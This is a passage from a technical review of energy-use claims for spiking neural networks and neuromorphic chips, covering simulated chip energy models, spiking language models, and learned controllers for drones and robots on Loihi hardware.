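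Yan and colleagues calculated energy use from recorded network activity and estimates of the hardware's energy use. They didn't measure the energy of a chip running either network. They used a separate hardware-modelling tool to check two of their assumptions about memory traffic in two configurations. The tool agreed with their counts, but this didn't verify the energy estimates.

The 5.7% break-even rate is approximate and depends mainly on the transport costs. Each hardware cost was varied by 50% in either direction. The arithmetic costs moved the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points and the weight-read cost by a few tenths of a point, while the transport costs moved it to anywhere between 3.4% and 10.8%. The transport costs are also the least certain part of the model, because the sparse cost comes from one chip and the dense cost from another.

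The model also describes a network that processes one still input for $T$ steps, gives an answer and then resets. The controller on the Delft group's drone keeps some of its state from one command to the next, so it doesn't spend $T$ steps on each input just to gain precision. The theorem about twins doesn't cover a network like that. A fair comparison would need a dense network with its own memory, and would have to count the energy that memory uses. The poor results for image and language networks therefore don't show whether spikes save energy in controllers.

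Finally, Yan and colleagues leave out control energy, which is used to schedule operations and decide which message goes first. Event-driven chips probably need more of it, so the omission may slightly favour the spiking network. Yan and colleagues also leave out static energy, which a chip uses whenever it is on, so a network that takes longer to answer uses more of it.

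## Energy use of whole chips and large spiking models

A chip's energy use includes static energy and everything else it consumes while idle. Papers on large spiking networks usually leave out static energy and much else. They report the network's energy use as the number of additions multiplied by the energy of one addition.

### The 45-nanometre convention

The usual formula is

$$E = 4.6\,\text{pJ} \times N_{\text{MAC}} + 0.9\,\text{pJ} \times N_{\text{AC}}$$

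$N_{\text{MAC}}$ is the number of multiply-accumulates, which a spiking network typically needs only in its first layer, where the input is ordinary numbers. $N_{\text{AC}}$ is the number of additions its spikes trigger. Both energy figures come from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz on circuits made in a 45-nanometre process.

The same convention assigns 4.6 pJ to every operation in a dense network, so a spiking network that performed the same number of operations would seem to use about a fifth of the energy. *BiSpikCLM* (2026), which describes a spiking language model, reports 9.43 millijoules (mJ) per sample for a version with 125 million parameters and 126.01 mJ for a dense model of that size. If it uses the standard figures, a factor of about 5 in this 13-fold saving comes from the lower energy assumed for each addition, and a factor of about 2.6 comes from doing fewer operations.

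The formula leaves out four things a neuromorphic chip does: it reads a weight from memory for every synaptic event, carries spikes between cores, makes all cores wait at the barrier for the slowest one, and draws static power the whole time.

*SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) examined the energy estimates in 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models from 2023 to 2026. Ten used the convention exactly and three used a close variant. None of the 17 reported a measurement on neuromorphic hardware. Oh and Lee found the papers by searching and did not try to collect every one, so the exact share means little, but the convention is clearly still normal practice.

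### From additions to powered chips

SpikeBill itself is a simulator that estimates what the convention leaves out. It takes a network, its spike rates and a list of chip parameters, then places the neurons and weights on cores and chips. Leaving out some smaller terms, the energy of one time step is

$$E = Y e_{\text{syn}} + N e_{\text{upd}} + M e_{\text{msg}} + n P t$$

for $Y$ synaptic events, $N$ neuron updates and $M$ messages, each multiplied by its own energy. The last term is static energy: $n$ chips, each drawing static power $P$, for a step that lasts $t$ seconds. The slowest core or the busiest link sets $t$, so one overloaded core makes every chip in the system draw static power for longer.

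Oh and Lee applied this to three published spiking transformers that classify photographs, using the spike rates from the original papers and parameters meant to resemble Loihi 2. The table gives millijoules per image.

| Estimate | Spike-driven Transformer V1 | Spikingformer | Spike-driven Transformer V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 4.5 | 7.5 | 32.8 |
| Events counted as a chip processes them | 8.5 | 7.4 | 24.2 |
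| With the chip's energy per synaptic event | 185 | 158 | 588 |
| With neuron updates and messages | 249 | 221 | 721 |
| With static power | 353 | 317 | 970 |
| Final estimate relative to published | 78 | 42 | 30 |

Most of the increase comes from the third row. Oh and Lee estimate that a synaptic event on Loihi 2 uses about 23 pJ, mainly because the core has to read a weight, whereas the conventional figure of 0.9 pJ covers only the addition. The corrections also change which network looks better, since the first transformer uses less energy than Spikingformer by the published estimates but more on the simulated chips.

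The networks need 164 to 189 chips each, largely because every group of cores that holds part of a convolutional layer needs its own copy of that layer's weights. Oh and Lee also calculated a lower limit on energy use, which no real system could reach, by assuming that the chips store each weight only once and that every uncertain parameter takes its most favourable value. Even at this limit, the three networks use 26, 14 and 10 times as much energy as their published estimates.

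None of this shows that spiking transformers use more energy than dense ones, because the convention leaves out memory for dense networks too, and Oh and Lee didn't estimate any dense network. But a high energy per synaptic event doesn't help a spiking network compete with a quantised twin on the same chip. In the typical case from Yan and colleagues, if a weight read uses 23 pJ, moving data uses 10.4 pJ per connection in the spiking network and 6.4 pJ in the twin.

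Oh and Lee have no chip measurements of their own. They checked SpikeBill against SANA-FE, a more detailed simulator of the first Loihi, and the two agreed on energy to within 0.25%. They acknowledge that this mainly confirms that both programs count events the same way. Intel doesn't publish energies per event for Loihi 2, so they multiplied the figures for the first Loihi by 0.65, a factor they fitted to published measurements of one network that steers a car. A second workload gave a similar factor, 0.56. For a third, an audio denoiser from Intel, the model predicted 0.16 to 0.31 milliwatts of dynamic power, but Intel had reported 3.48, 11 to 22 times as much.

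If the same error affected the transformers, their true energy use would be higher than SpikeBill's estimates. But one run of the car-steering network gives a factor of 0.33, which Oh and Lee can't explain. Applying that factor would lower the three ratios to 52, 28 and 19. The claim that the convention underestimates energy use by a factor of ten or more is therefore much more certain than any of the exact ratios.

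### Static power

On measured Loihi 2 workloads, according to Oh and Lee, static power makes up 58 to 88% of the total. Published measurements put it between 0.15 and 0.55 watts per chip. This limits what sparse events can save, because a spike that never occurs saves only dynamic energy. If $f$ is the static share and sparsity divides the dynamic energy by $k$, the new total as a fraction of the old one is

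$$f + \frac{1-f}{k}$$

as long as the chip stays on for the same time. Halving the dynamic energy reduces the total by 21% if the static share is 58%, and by 6% if it is 88%. Even a network that never fired would still use 58 or 88% as much energy as before.

Sparsity can also reduce static energy if it lets the chip finish sooner, provided the next input is already waiting or the chip can switch off. A flight controller that has to issue a command every five milliseconds saves no static energy by finishing in one, unless the chip can switch off for the other four.

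Engineers can put a chip to sleep by duty-cycling it (running it in short bursts with pauses in between) or by power gating (cutting the supply to idle circuits). Either method saves energy only if the static energy avoided during the pause exceeds the energy needed to wake the chip. For a chip that draws 0.23 watts when idle, a one-second pause saves up to 230 mJ, but a four-millisecond pause saves less than 1 mJ. Waking the chip may also require reloading weights and membrane potentials lost when the power was cut. Power gating therefore suits a sensor that checks a bridge once a minute, but is poorly suited to a controller that needs its recent state for the next command.

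The alternative is a chip with very low static power. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites static power of about 0.42 milliwatts for Speck, a chip that combines an event camera with a spiking processor, and total power of 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. Static power is therefore about 60% of the total when there is little activity and about 3% when the chip is busiest, so sparse events can greatly reduce total power over much of that range.

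Published energy figures also differ in what they include. Oh and Lee describe two reports of the same keyword-spotting measurement on the first Loihi chip. One gives 270 microjoules per inference and the other gives 37. The lower figure leaves out about 70 milliwatts drawn by conventional processors on the same chip.

### Measured savings on small audio and sensing tasks

The best case for neuromorphic chips comes from small networks that process one input at a time. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications*, Shoesmith, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks to recognise spoken digits in German and English. They ran the networks on one Loihi 2 chip and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with a graphics processor (GPU), and measured the energy used per recording in millijoules.

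| Hidden neurons | Loihi 2 | Jetson, one recording at a time | Jetson, batches of 64 or 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.19 | 82.3 | 3.7 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 85.0 | 6.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 92.0 | 15.5 |

With one recording at a time, Loihi 2 uses 184 to 433 times less energy than the GPU, with almost no loss of accuracy. Batching reduces the advantage to between 19 and 31 times. A small network leaves most of the GPU idle, and the processor spends much of its time starting three small programs for every time step. In a batch, many recordings share that overhead.

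Batching makes the GPU slower to respond. A batch takes 103 to 161 milliseconds, while Loihi 2 processes a recording in less than 3, and a smart speaker with one microphone doesn't have 128 recordings to process at once. The unbatched comparison is therefore more relevant to such a device, but the batched figures show that most of the 433-fold difference comes from leaving most of the GPU's capacity unused.

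The GPU and Loihi 2 also ran the same spiking network, which is a poor match for a GPU, and the GPU used 32-bit numbers while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights. The measurements show that Loihi 2 runs spiking networks efficiently, but not how much energy a good dense keyword spotter would need on low-power hardware.

The Loihi 2 figures probably also leave out part of the chip's static power. Subtracting dynamic from total energy and dividing by the running time gives static power of 34, 51 and 74 milliwatts for the three networks. These values are well below the lowest whole-chip figure of 150 milliwatts, and they grow with the size of the network. Shoesmith and colleagues probably counted static power only for the cores in use, which Oh and Lee say is common in reports that rely on Intel's software. With static power of 0.23 watts for the whole chip, the smallest network would use about 0.65 mJ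 rather than 0.19 mJ. The advantage would fall to about 130 times without batching and 6 times with it.

A device that listens for words all day also uses most of its energy while idle. The Jetson figures imply an idle power of about 2.3 watts, ten times the 0.23 watts assumed for Loihi 2. If words are rare and neither device enters a sleep mode, Loihi 2's total energy use approaches one tenth of the Jetson's, no matter how few spikes the network sends.

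*EdgeSpike* (Lundström-Imanov and Yilmaz, 2026) reports results for five sensing tasks, including gesture recognition and machinery fault detection. On neuromorphic chips, its spiking networks used 18 to 47 times less energy than dense networks with 8-bit numbers on a Cortex-M4, an ordinary microcontroller. When both kinds of network ran on the microcontroller, the spiking networks used only 4.6 to 7.9 times less energy, so much of the larger saving comes from changing the chip. The spiking networks were also 1.2 percentage points less accurate on average.

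These results deserve less weight than the audio measurements. The paper describes Loihi 2 as running at 120 megahertz, although its cores share no clock. It also says that a dense network using 9.5 mJ once a second would run for 312 days on a two-watt-hour battery, but that battery holds 7,200 joules, enough for about nine days.

The measurements therefore give some support to step 1 of the safety argument, that spiking controllers save a lot of energy, for small networks with one stream of input. They give much less support to step 2, that sparse events cause the savings, because local memory, 8-bit weights, low idle power and an underused GPU also contribute to the measured ratios, and these experiments don't separate the effects. The robot measurements come closer to the controllers that matter for safety.

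### Large language models

Developers have built much larger spiking networks since 2025, but claims about their energy use are based mostly on calculations. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, trained on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. The smaller model began to answer a prompt of four million tokens (pieces of text) more than 100 times faster than a conventional baseline. About 69% of its spike signals were zero. The paper cites this as support for lower power use, but mentions neuromorphic hardware only as something the design might inspire.

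*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) reports a much smaller speedup, on Nvidia GPUs, for a model with five billion parameters. The model began responding to a four-million-token prompt ten times sooner than Qwen3-4B, the dense model its developers converted to make it. The speedup comes from a form of attention that needs less computation to relate each token to earlier ones, and not from spikes.

For the spiking version, the developers designed a matrix-multiplication circuit in a 28-nanometre process and simulated it with real network inputs. In simulation, it drew 161 milliwatts, while a circuit they designed for 8-bit numbers drew 310 at the same clock speed. This is better evidence than an operation count because the simulation includes the circuit's switching activity. But nobody had manufactured the circuit, and it receives its weights from outside, so the comparison leaves out the power used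 by the memory that stores them. The spiking circuit would use about half the energy only if both circuits finished the same work in the same time.

Other recent papers state more clearly what they calculated. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports theoretical energy, the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, and says that work in the field typically abstracts away the hardware. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) uses a latency code and calls its energy figure a proxy rather than a measurement. It warns that energy use that doesn't depend on the number of spikes can dominate on digital chips, and it claims no overall advantage over dense networks.

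A model called spiking may also do almost all of its computation without spikes. Oh and Lee recorded the activity of SpikeGPT, a language model with 216 million parameters, and found that spikes caused only about three in every 100,000 synaptic events, while ordinary numbers passed between its layers caused the rest. They estimate it would use 3.59 mJ per token on 16 simulated chips, nearly all of it for dense computation.

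*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* adapts a non-spiking language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2 and measures its energy use. The model's weights are all −1, 0 or 1 times a scaling factor, so additions can replace multiplications, and its activations are 16-bit numbers. It used 405 mJ per token when generating text. Two dense transformers with 400 and 500 million parameters, running on a Jetson Orin Nano, used between 719 and about 1,200 mJ per token, depending on the length of the text.

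The saving is therefore a factor of about two to three, but hardware was not the only difference. The transformers used 16-bit floating-point numbers, while the model on Loihi 2 had 8-bit weights. The larger transformer also averaged 51% on six language tests, against about 40% for the Loihi model, so some of the energy difference may come from running a better model.

The advantage also depends on how much work the GPU can do in parallel. A model has to generate tokens one at a time, but it can read many prompt tokens at once. Loihi 2 used 3.7 mJ per token for reading at every prompt length. With the same model, an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, used 6.1 mJ per token on a 500-token prompt but 0.9 mJ on a 16,000-token prompt.

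This project also shows that extrapolating from one chip can be misleading. Its researchers had estimated 59 mJ per generated token from a single-chip test, about a seventh of what 24 chips later used. Oh and Lee calculate that the full system drew 16.8 watts rather than the estimated 4.2, although the estimate had already included the idle power of all 24 chips. They suspect the extra power went to the links between chips and the conventional processors that manage them. During generation, each token passes through the chips in sequence, so most chips are idle at any moment but still draw power.

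Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, made this model sparser by adding a threshold before each layer and training the network so that activations below it become zero. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-accumulates with little loss of performance. They project up to 16 times less energy per token and up to 37 times lower latency than a comparable transformer on an edge GPU.

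These figures are projected from the earlier measurements of the dense model, not measured on the sparse one. Richter and colleagues assume that power stays constant, so energy falls only in proportion to run time. If barriers or links between chips limit speed, skipping arithmetic will save less energy than they expect. If the projection is right, it would support the part of step 2 about sparse events, though these events carry multi-bit numbers instead of one-bit spikes.

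*SpikeMLLM* mentions an accelerator, built on a reprogrammable chip, for a spiking model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its energy efficiency was 19.8 times that of a GPU. This suggests that custom hardware can help large spiking models, but the paper gives no figure for a quantised, non-spiking version of the model on a custom accelerator.

### A chip "478 times faster" than a GPU

*Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, July 2026) reported on a chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The university's announcement, *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), gives the same ratio. The ratio compares speed on one task, so it does not show that brain-like chips use hundreds of times less energy than GPUs.

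The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain from medical images. It uses a neural dynamical system, which combines a neural network with equations for how something changes over time and solves them in many small steps. The chip computes inside a memory made of memristors and uses the gradual drift of their conductance, which is usually a problem, as part of the calculation. According to the abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the complete system was 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100. The headline uses the top of this range, which the abstract says comes from "hardware measurements and simulations".

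The baseline for the energy claim is other specialised chips for neural dynamical systems, not the A100. The chip consumed 12 to 25 times less power than those chips. The A100 is also a general-purpose processor from 2020. Neither the abstract nor the university's announcement mentions spikes, so the result is evidence about computing inside memory but not about whether sparse events save energy.

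### Intel's long-term plans

Intel, which makes Loihi 2, doesn't seem to expect a quick replacement for GPUs. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, hopes to develop a new chip architecture over 10 to 15 years, and it may be neuromorphic (Peddie, 2026, *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). His benchmark is the brain, which runs on 20 watts, while AI racks draw thousands of times more power. But a rack can answer many users at once, so the difference in energy per answer is much smaller.

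## Learned controllers on neuromorphic chips

Controllers should suit event-driven hardware better than image classifiers or language models do. A robot's position and speed change only slightly from one sensor reading to the next, so a controller that responds only to changes needs little computation. Readings also arrive one at a time, so a GPU can't save energy by processing them in batches. Several groups have run learned controllers on neuromorphic chips, and a few have used them to fly drones.

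### Sending only the changes

A sigma-delta network is a dense network whose neurons send changes in their activations instead of the activations themselves. Each neuron remembers the value it last reported, $x_{\text{ref}}$. At every time step, it compares this with its current value $x$ and sends the difference

$$s[t] = x[t] - x_{\text{ref}}[t-1]$$

if the size of the difference is more than a threshold $\vartheta$. Otherwise it sends nothing. After a message, the sender adds $s[t]$ to its reference value and the receiver adds it to a running total, so the two agree again. (Delta is the difference, and sigma is the sum.)

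For example, suppose a neuron has a threshold of 0.1 and last reported a value of 0.50, and its next four values are 0.53, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.63. The first two are within 0.1 of 0.50, so the neuron sends nothing. The third differs from 0.50 by 0.12, so the neuron sends that difference. The fourth is only 0.01 higher than the third, so it sends nothing. The neuron sends one message instead of four, and the receiver's copy is never off by more than 0.1.

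The method works because a layer's weighted sum is linear. If an input rises by 0.12, the sum rises by 0.12 times the weight, and the receiving neuron can add this to its old total instead of recalculating the whole sum. With a threshold of zero, the network gives the same output as the dense one. A higher threshold reduces the number of messages but makes the output less accurate. Each difference takes several bits, so these networks use graded spikes. Unlike a rate code, they don't need many time steps for each input. Silence means "no change" rather than "zero", so someone who starts recording the messages halfway through a flight can't tell what value any neuron holds.

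Intel's researchers applied sigma-delta networks to video and audio on Loihi 2 (Shrestha, Timcheck and colleagues, *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2*, 2023). Brehove, Tumpa and colleagues converted PilotNet, which steers a car from camera images, into a sigma-delta network on the same chip (*Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2*, 2025). They report that the converted network used over 16 times less energy per frame than a conventional deployment. Moving data on and off the chip limited the network's speed, and they warn that an ordinary camera, which delivers whole frames, may not make full use of event-driven hardware.

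### The Astrobee controller

Astrobee is a small free-flying robot that NASA operates inside the International Space Station. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) trained a dense network to steer a simulated Astrobee by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). They then converted it into a sigma-delta network with a threshold of 0.1. The network's 12 inputs are the robot's velocity, its rotation rate, and how far its position and orientation are from the goal. It has two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and its 6 outputs are forces and torques.

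Loihi 2 and the simulator ran in a closed loop, so each command moved the simulated robot, and the robot's new state became the next input. The robot performed ten undocking manoeuvres, each half a metre in a straight line, and ten random ones. In the random manoeuvres, the goal was up to half a metre away along each axis and rotated by up to about 60 degrees. For comparison, the original dense network ran the same tests on a Quadro RTX 8000, a workstation graphics card.

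| Measure | Dense network on GPU | Sigma-delta network on Loihi 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per inference | 0.217 J | 0.013 J |
| Dynamic energy per inference | 0.069 J | 0.008 J |
| Inferences per second | 202 | 472 |
| Final position error, random | 0.060 m | 0.402 m |
| Final orientation error, random | 0.6° | 9.1° |
| Final position error, undocking | 0.021 m | 0.202 m |
| Final orientation error, undocking | 0.2° | 5.2° |

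(The energy and speed figures are from the random manoeuvres.)

Loihi 2 used about 17 times less energy per inference. Stewart and colleagues give the figure as "about 20x", but that is for energy multiplied by latency. More importantly, they acknowledge that the two controllers didn't perform equally well. After undocking, the Loihi controller's robot was still 0.2 metres from a goal that had been 0.5 metres away at the start. It did worse in the random manoeuvres, where it ended 0.40 metres from its goal. A robot that never moved would have ended about 0.48 metres away on average, if the goals were spread evenly over their range. The Loihi controller was much better at turning the robot than at moving it.

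Stewart and colleagues suggest that some applications could accept this loss of accuracy in return for the energy savings. That may be true, but the result is a trade-off between energy and accuracy, not evidence that the neuromorphic controller does the same job with less energy.

### Small errors in a closed loop

A controller's error moves the robot and so changes the controller's next input, whereas an image classifier's error on one photograph doesn't affect the next. *Error Amplification Limits ANN-to-SNN Conversion in Continuous Control* (2026) examines this problem in controllers converted from dense to spiking networks, including one for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. To separate the errors in individual actions from their effect on later inputs, the researchers replaced the dense network's actions with the spiking network's but kept the robot in the states that the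 dense network would have reached. The two networks' individual actions were close. When the spiking network controlled the robot throughout, the robot's path diverged greatly from the one it took under the dense network.

The researchers trace this to errors in successive actions that tend to point the same way. If 200 errors of equal size had random signs, most would cancel and they would typically add up to about 14 times one error, compared with 200 times if they all had the same sign. So a guaranteed limit on the error in each command wouldn't by itself limit how far the robot strays.

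Feedback can correct a drift only if the controller can detect it. If the Astrobee network's inputs are in metres and metres per second, a threshold of 0.1 would make a robot drifting at 0.05 metres per second look stationary to the controller. This would fit the finding by Stewart and colleagues that the robot settled stably in the wrong place. They think the cause is probably accumulated errors from the spike encoding and from rounding numbers to integers. Running the converted network with a threshold of zero would help separate these two sources of error.

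An overseer can't assume that a converted controller will pass the tests its dense original passed. The original Astrobee policy would have passed a test that required it to stop within ten centimetres of the undocking goal, but the converted version would have failed.

### What the energy was used for

The Astrobee policy needs 12 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 6 = 5,248 multiply-accumulates per command. At the conventional 4.6 pJ each, that is about 24 nanojoules. Loihi 2 used 13 million nanojoules and the GPU used 217 million, so arithmetic accounts for roughly one part in 540,000 of the energy used on Loihi 2 and one part in nine million on the GPU. Even at Oh and Lee's much higher estimate of 23 pJ per synaptic event, and with every neuron sending a message at every step, the events would use only about a hundred-thousandth of Loihi 2's total.

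Sparse events therefore can't explain the 17-fold saving. The energy and speed figures imply that the Loihi 2 system drew about 6 watts and the graphics card about 44, and Loihi 2 completed more than twice as many inferences a second. Nearly all the energy in both systems went to overhead. About 2.4 of Loihi 2's 6 watts were static power, or 0.3 watts per chip if divided evenly among the eight on the board, although the network fits on one. The threshold of 0.1 can't have saved more than a tiny amount of energy, and it may have reduced accuracy a lot.

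Stewart and colleagues expect larger policies to benefit more from neuromorphic hardware. Larger policies probably would, since the overhead would be spread over more work, but this policy is very far from using as much energy on synaptic events as on overhead. At 23 pJ per event, matching the overhead measured here would take about 570 million synaptic events per command, and a Loihi 2 chip has only 120 million synapses.

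Stewart and colleagues compared Loihi 2 with a workstation card, which their simulator requires, but not with a microcontroller. Nobody would put such a card on Astrobee, and a similar policy had already run on the real robot's embedded processor in space. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) lists a common flight-control microcontroller at about 100 milliwatts. If it issued 472 commands a second, it would have 68 clock cycles for each multiply-accumulate, which should be enough, and would use about 0.2 mJ per command, around 60 times less than Loihi 2. This rough estimate compares one chip with a whole board, but the margin is large.

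*Spiking Neural Network Control of a Flapping-Wing Robot on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (El Filali, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a measurement on a real robot, a 26-gram butterfly flown with a microcontroller that costs about five dollars. The paper's dense baseline network has about 64,000 weights, twelve times as many as the Astrobee policy. Running it drew 33 milliwatts above idle at 100 commands a second, or 0.33 mJ per command. The Astrobee policy used 8 mJ of dynamic energy on Loihi 2.

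El Filali and colleagues also compared spiking and dense controllers on the same chip, so theirs is the cleanest test of sparse events in a flying robot. Two spiking networks, trained to imitate a conventional controller, estimate the robot's attitude and adjust its wingbeat. The dense controller is recurrent, so it also has memory.

| Network on the microcontroller | Time per command, ordinary code | Time per command, vector instructions |
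| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 1,059 µs | 649 µs |
| Spiking, skipping silent neurons | 680 µs | 558 µs |

In ordinary code, the spiking network was 36% faster than the dense one and drew 18% less power above idle. It was faster because the processor skipped silent neurons. When the processor went through every neuron, the spiking network was about as slow as the dense one. Vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, reduced the advantage to 14%. They help the dense network more because its work is more regular. El Filali and colleagues say they have not yet compared the spiking network with a quantised dense one, which might reduce the advantage further. Sparse events save some time and power here, as step 2 of the safety argument requires, but the savings are not several-fold.

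### A spiking controller for the Crazyflie

*Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Van den Berghe, Stroobants and colleagues, 2025) describes a spiking controller for the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadrotor that many research groups use. The team trained it in simulation, with a conventional network flying the drone at the start of each training run. The controller has 18 inputs, hidden layers of 256 and 128 leaky neurons, and an output for each of the four motors. It issues 100 commands a second.

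With the spiking controller, the real drone flew circles, squares and figures of eight, oscillating slightly. The controller's average position error was 0.04 metres, compared with 0.10 metres for the best dense controller, but its path-following error was slightly larger (0.24 against 0.21 metres). Van den Berghe and colleagues also describe it as less reliable than the dense controllers.

The dense controllers needed their own recent commands as an extra input, and a dense controller without this input couldn't keep the drone stable. The spiking network didn't need it because its membrane potentials already carry information from earlier steps. This is an advantage, but it also affects the comparison of computation, because roughly 8,200 of the dense network's about 13,700 multiply-accumulates per command process the 32 past commands. The spiking network performs about 4,600 multiply-accumulates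 and 12,200 additions per command, and needs nearly three times as much memory. A small recurrent dense network, like the one in the butterfly study, might also avoid the extra input and would make a fairer comparison.

Van den Berghe and colleagues calculated that the controller would use 97 nanojoules per command on the first Loihi chip. They had no neuromorphic hardware small enough for a Crazyflie, and they say the flights were meant to show feasibility, not energy savings. Their calculation includes the energy of a synaptic event once per spike rather than once for each connection the spike reaches. Counting all 12,200 additions gives about 320 nanojoules. Updating a neuron on this chip takes 52 picojoules even when the neuron is inactive, and 81 picojoules when it is active, according to figures that Dupeyroux and colleagues cite.

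Static power matters far more than either correction. Measurements of a board with 32 Loihi chips suggest that each chip draws about 28 milliwatts of static power. At 100 commands a second, that adds 280,000 nanojoules per command.

### Neuromorphic vision in flight

Those board measurements come from Paredes-Vallés and colleagues. Their drone remains the strongest demonstration of a neuromorphic chip running both vision and control in flight. It hovered, landed and flew sideways without an external positioning system, and could land under flickering lights. Its vision failed only in near darkness. The learned control layer was the weaker part. With it, the drone couldn't reach the highest sideways speed requested, but it could with a simple hand-tuned controller and the same vision network.

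The paper reports 27 microjoules per inference, which counts only power above idle. The 32-chip test board drew 0.938 watts when idle and 0.946 watts when running the network on a recording of fast flight. If static power divides evenly between chips, the two on the drone draw about 56 milliwatts of it. At 200 commands a second, that adds 280 microjoules per command, which brings the total to more than ten times the published figure.

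In the same tests, a recording of slow flight contained 29 camera events per inference, compared with 187 for fast flight. The sparser input cut the energy used above idle from 27 to 7 microjoules per inference and raised the maximum speed from 274 to 1,637 inferences a second. The board's total power stayed at about 0.95 watts, so sparser input saves very little energy at a fixed 200 commands a second.

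A Jetson Nano, another small Nvidia computer, used about 3,000 times more energy above idle, but it was simulating the spiking network in general-purpose software. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues say that a dense network would run more efficiently on the Jetson Nano. Dense networks were also more accurate. The spiking network's motion estimates had 50% larger errors than those of the best dense network.

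*Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (Jiang, Zhou and Fang, 2026) describes a newer drone that flies around obstacles to a goal. Its task is harder than the earlier drone's, but less of its computation runs on neuromorphic hardware. It succeeded in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor flights. In simulation, the spiking version and a dense counterpart each reached the goal in 139 of 144 trials, so this comparison does hold performance roughly equal.

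The navigation network used 0.81 mJ per inference above idle on a pair of first-generation Loihi chips. Its dense counterpart used 3.02 mJ on a Jetson Orin NX in power-saving mode and 6.55 mJ in high-performance mode. This is good evidence that a neuromorphic chip can do the same job with several times less dynamic energy than a small GPU computer. The comparison did not include a microcontroller or count idle power.

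The whole drone didn't save that energy, however. The Loihi chips were on the ground, attached to a desktop computer that communicated with the drone by radio, and the vision networks ran on a Jetson on board. Jiang and colleagues estimate, using the 45-nanometre convention, that spiking vision uses only 19.57% as much energy as dense vision. Their spiking network performs 563.02 million additions and the dense one 563.18 million multiply-accumulates. Because these counts are almost equal, the estimated saving comes from the lower energy that the convention assigns to an addition rather than from sparsity.

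Neuromorphic chips can also react faster than conventional processors, which might matter more than energy in some robots. In *Event-driven Vision and Control for UAVs on a Neuromorphic Chip* (Vitale, Renner and colleagues, 2021), a drone on a fixed mount followed a rotating line. The Loihi chip updated its estimate of the angle 20,000 times a second, compared with 1,000 times for a conventional processor, and the drone tracked fast rotations more accurately with Loihi. But the drone's motors took 100 to 150 milliseconds to respond, so most of the extra speed went unused.

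### Several networks on one chip

Controllers that do more than one thing usually rely on a conventional processor to coordinate their networks. In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) moved this coordination onto Loihi 2. Their system controls a robot arm that has to find the right socket and insert a plug. One group of neurons selects a socket to look at, another stores which sockets the system has rejected, a third passes the selected part of the image to a classifier, and a fourth steers the arm. A few more neurons switch the system from searching to moving once it finds the right socket.

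The system has about 30,000 neurons and occupies two or three chips. Each time step takes 88 milliseconds and uses 78 mJ, of which 59 mJ is dynamic. Eames and colleagues compare this step time with the 53 milliseconds that an object detector takes on a Raspberry Pi with an AI accelerator. But the detector gives an answer in that time, whereas the spiking system needs five to six seconds to classify a socket. At a total power of 0.88 watts, it uses nearly 5 joules per socket. Eames and colleagues assume that an equivalent system on GPUs would draw tens of watts, but they didn't build one. The power of a GPU version isn't the right comparison, because a conventional program could crop the image and run a small classifier once.

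Dynamic power is about three quarters of this system's total, so sparser activity could save much more power than in the other controllers. But the system is fragile. Eames and colleagues had to adjust 104 parameters, mostly by trial and error. The compiler doesn't always divide the network among cores in the same way, which slightly changes when spikes arrive. They say the difference would be negligible in most networks, but in theirs it affected which neurons became active and when. With many layouts, the system misclassified the Ethernet socket. Even attaching a probe to record activity could change the system's behaviour.

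The same source code and weights can produce a controller that works on one run and fails on the next, so an engineer would have to test and save the compiled layout as well as the network. In these experiments, the chip processed only recorded camera data, and a software simulation of the chip ran the robot tests. In 250 trials with a simulated arm, the system reached the correct socket 68% of the time. On a real arm, with only the main components in use, it inserted the plug in 70% of trials.

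### The power budget of a small drone

Suppose a neuromorphic controller used no energy at all. If computation takes a share $c$ of a drone's power, removing it would extend the flight by a fraction

$$\frac{c}{1-c}$$

of its original length, as long as the weight stays the same.

For small drones, $c$ is a few per cent at most. The Crazyflie's battery lasts about seven minutes in flight, which implies an average draw of 7.6 watts. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) attributes about 7.3 watts of this to the motors and 277 milliwatts to all of the original electronics. A board that navigates with a dense network adds as little as 64 milliwatts, including its camera. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) finds that such a board takes at most 1.64% of the total power.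 *Fully On-board Low-Power Localization with Multizone Time-of-Flight Sensors on Nano-UAVs* (2022) describes another Crazyflie whose sensing and processing take about 7% of its power, including distance sensors that draw 320 milliwatts each.

| What becomes free | Share of total power | Extra time on a seven-minute flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation board, most efficient setting | 0.8% | 3 seconds |
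| Navigation board, highest share | 1.64% | 7 seconds |
| All original electronics | 3.6% | 16 seconds |
| All sensing and processing, with distance sensors | 7% | 32 seconds |

The last two rows include sensors, radio and other parts that a better neural-network chip wouldn't replace. Even a controller that used no energy would therefore add only seconds of flight time.

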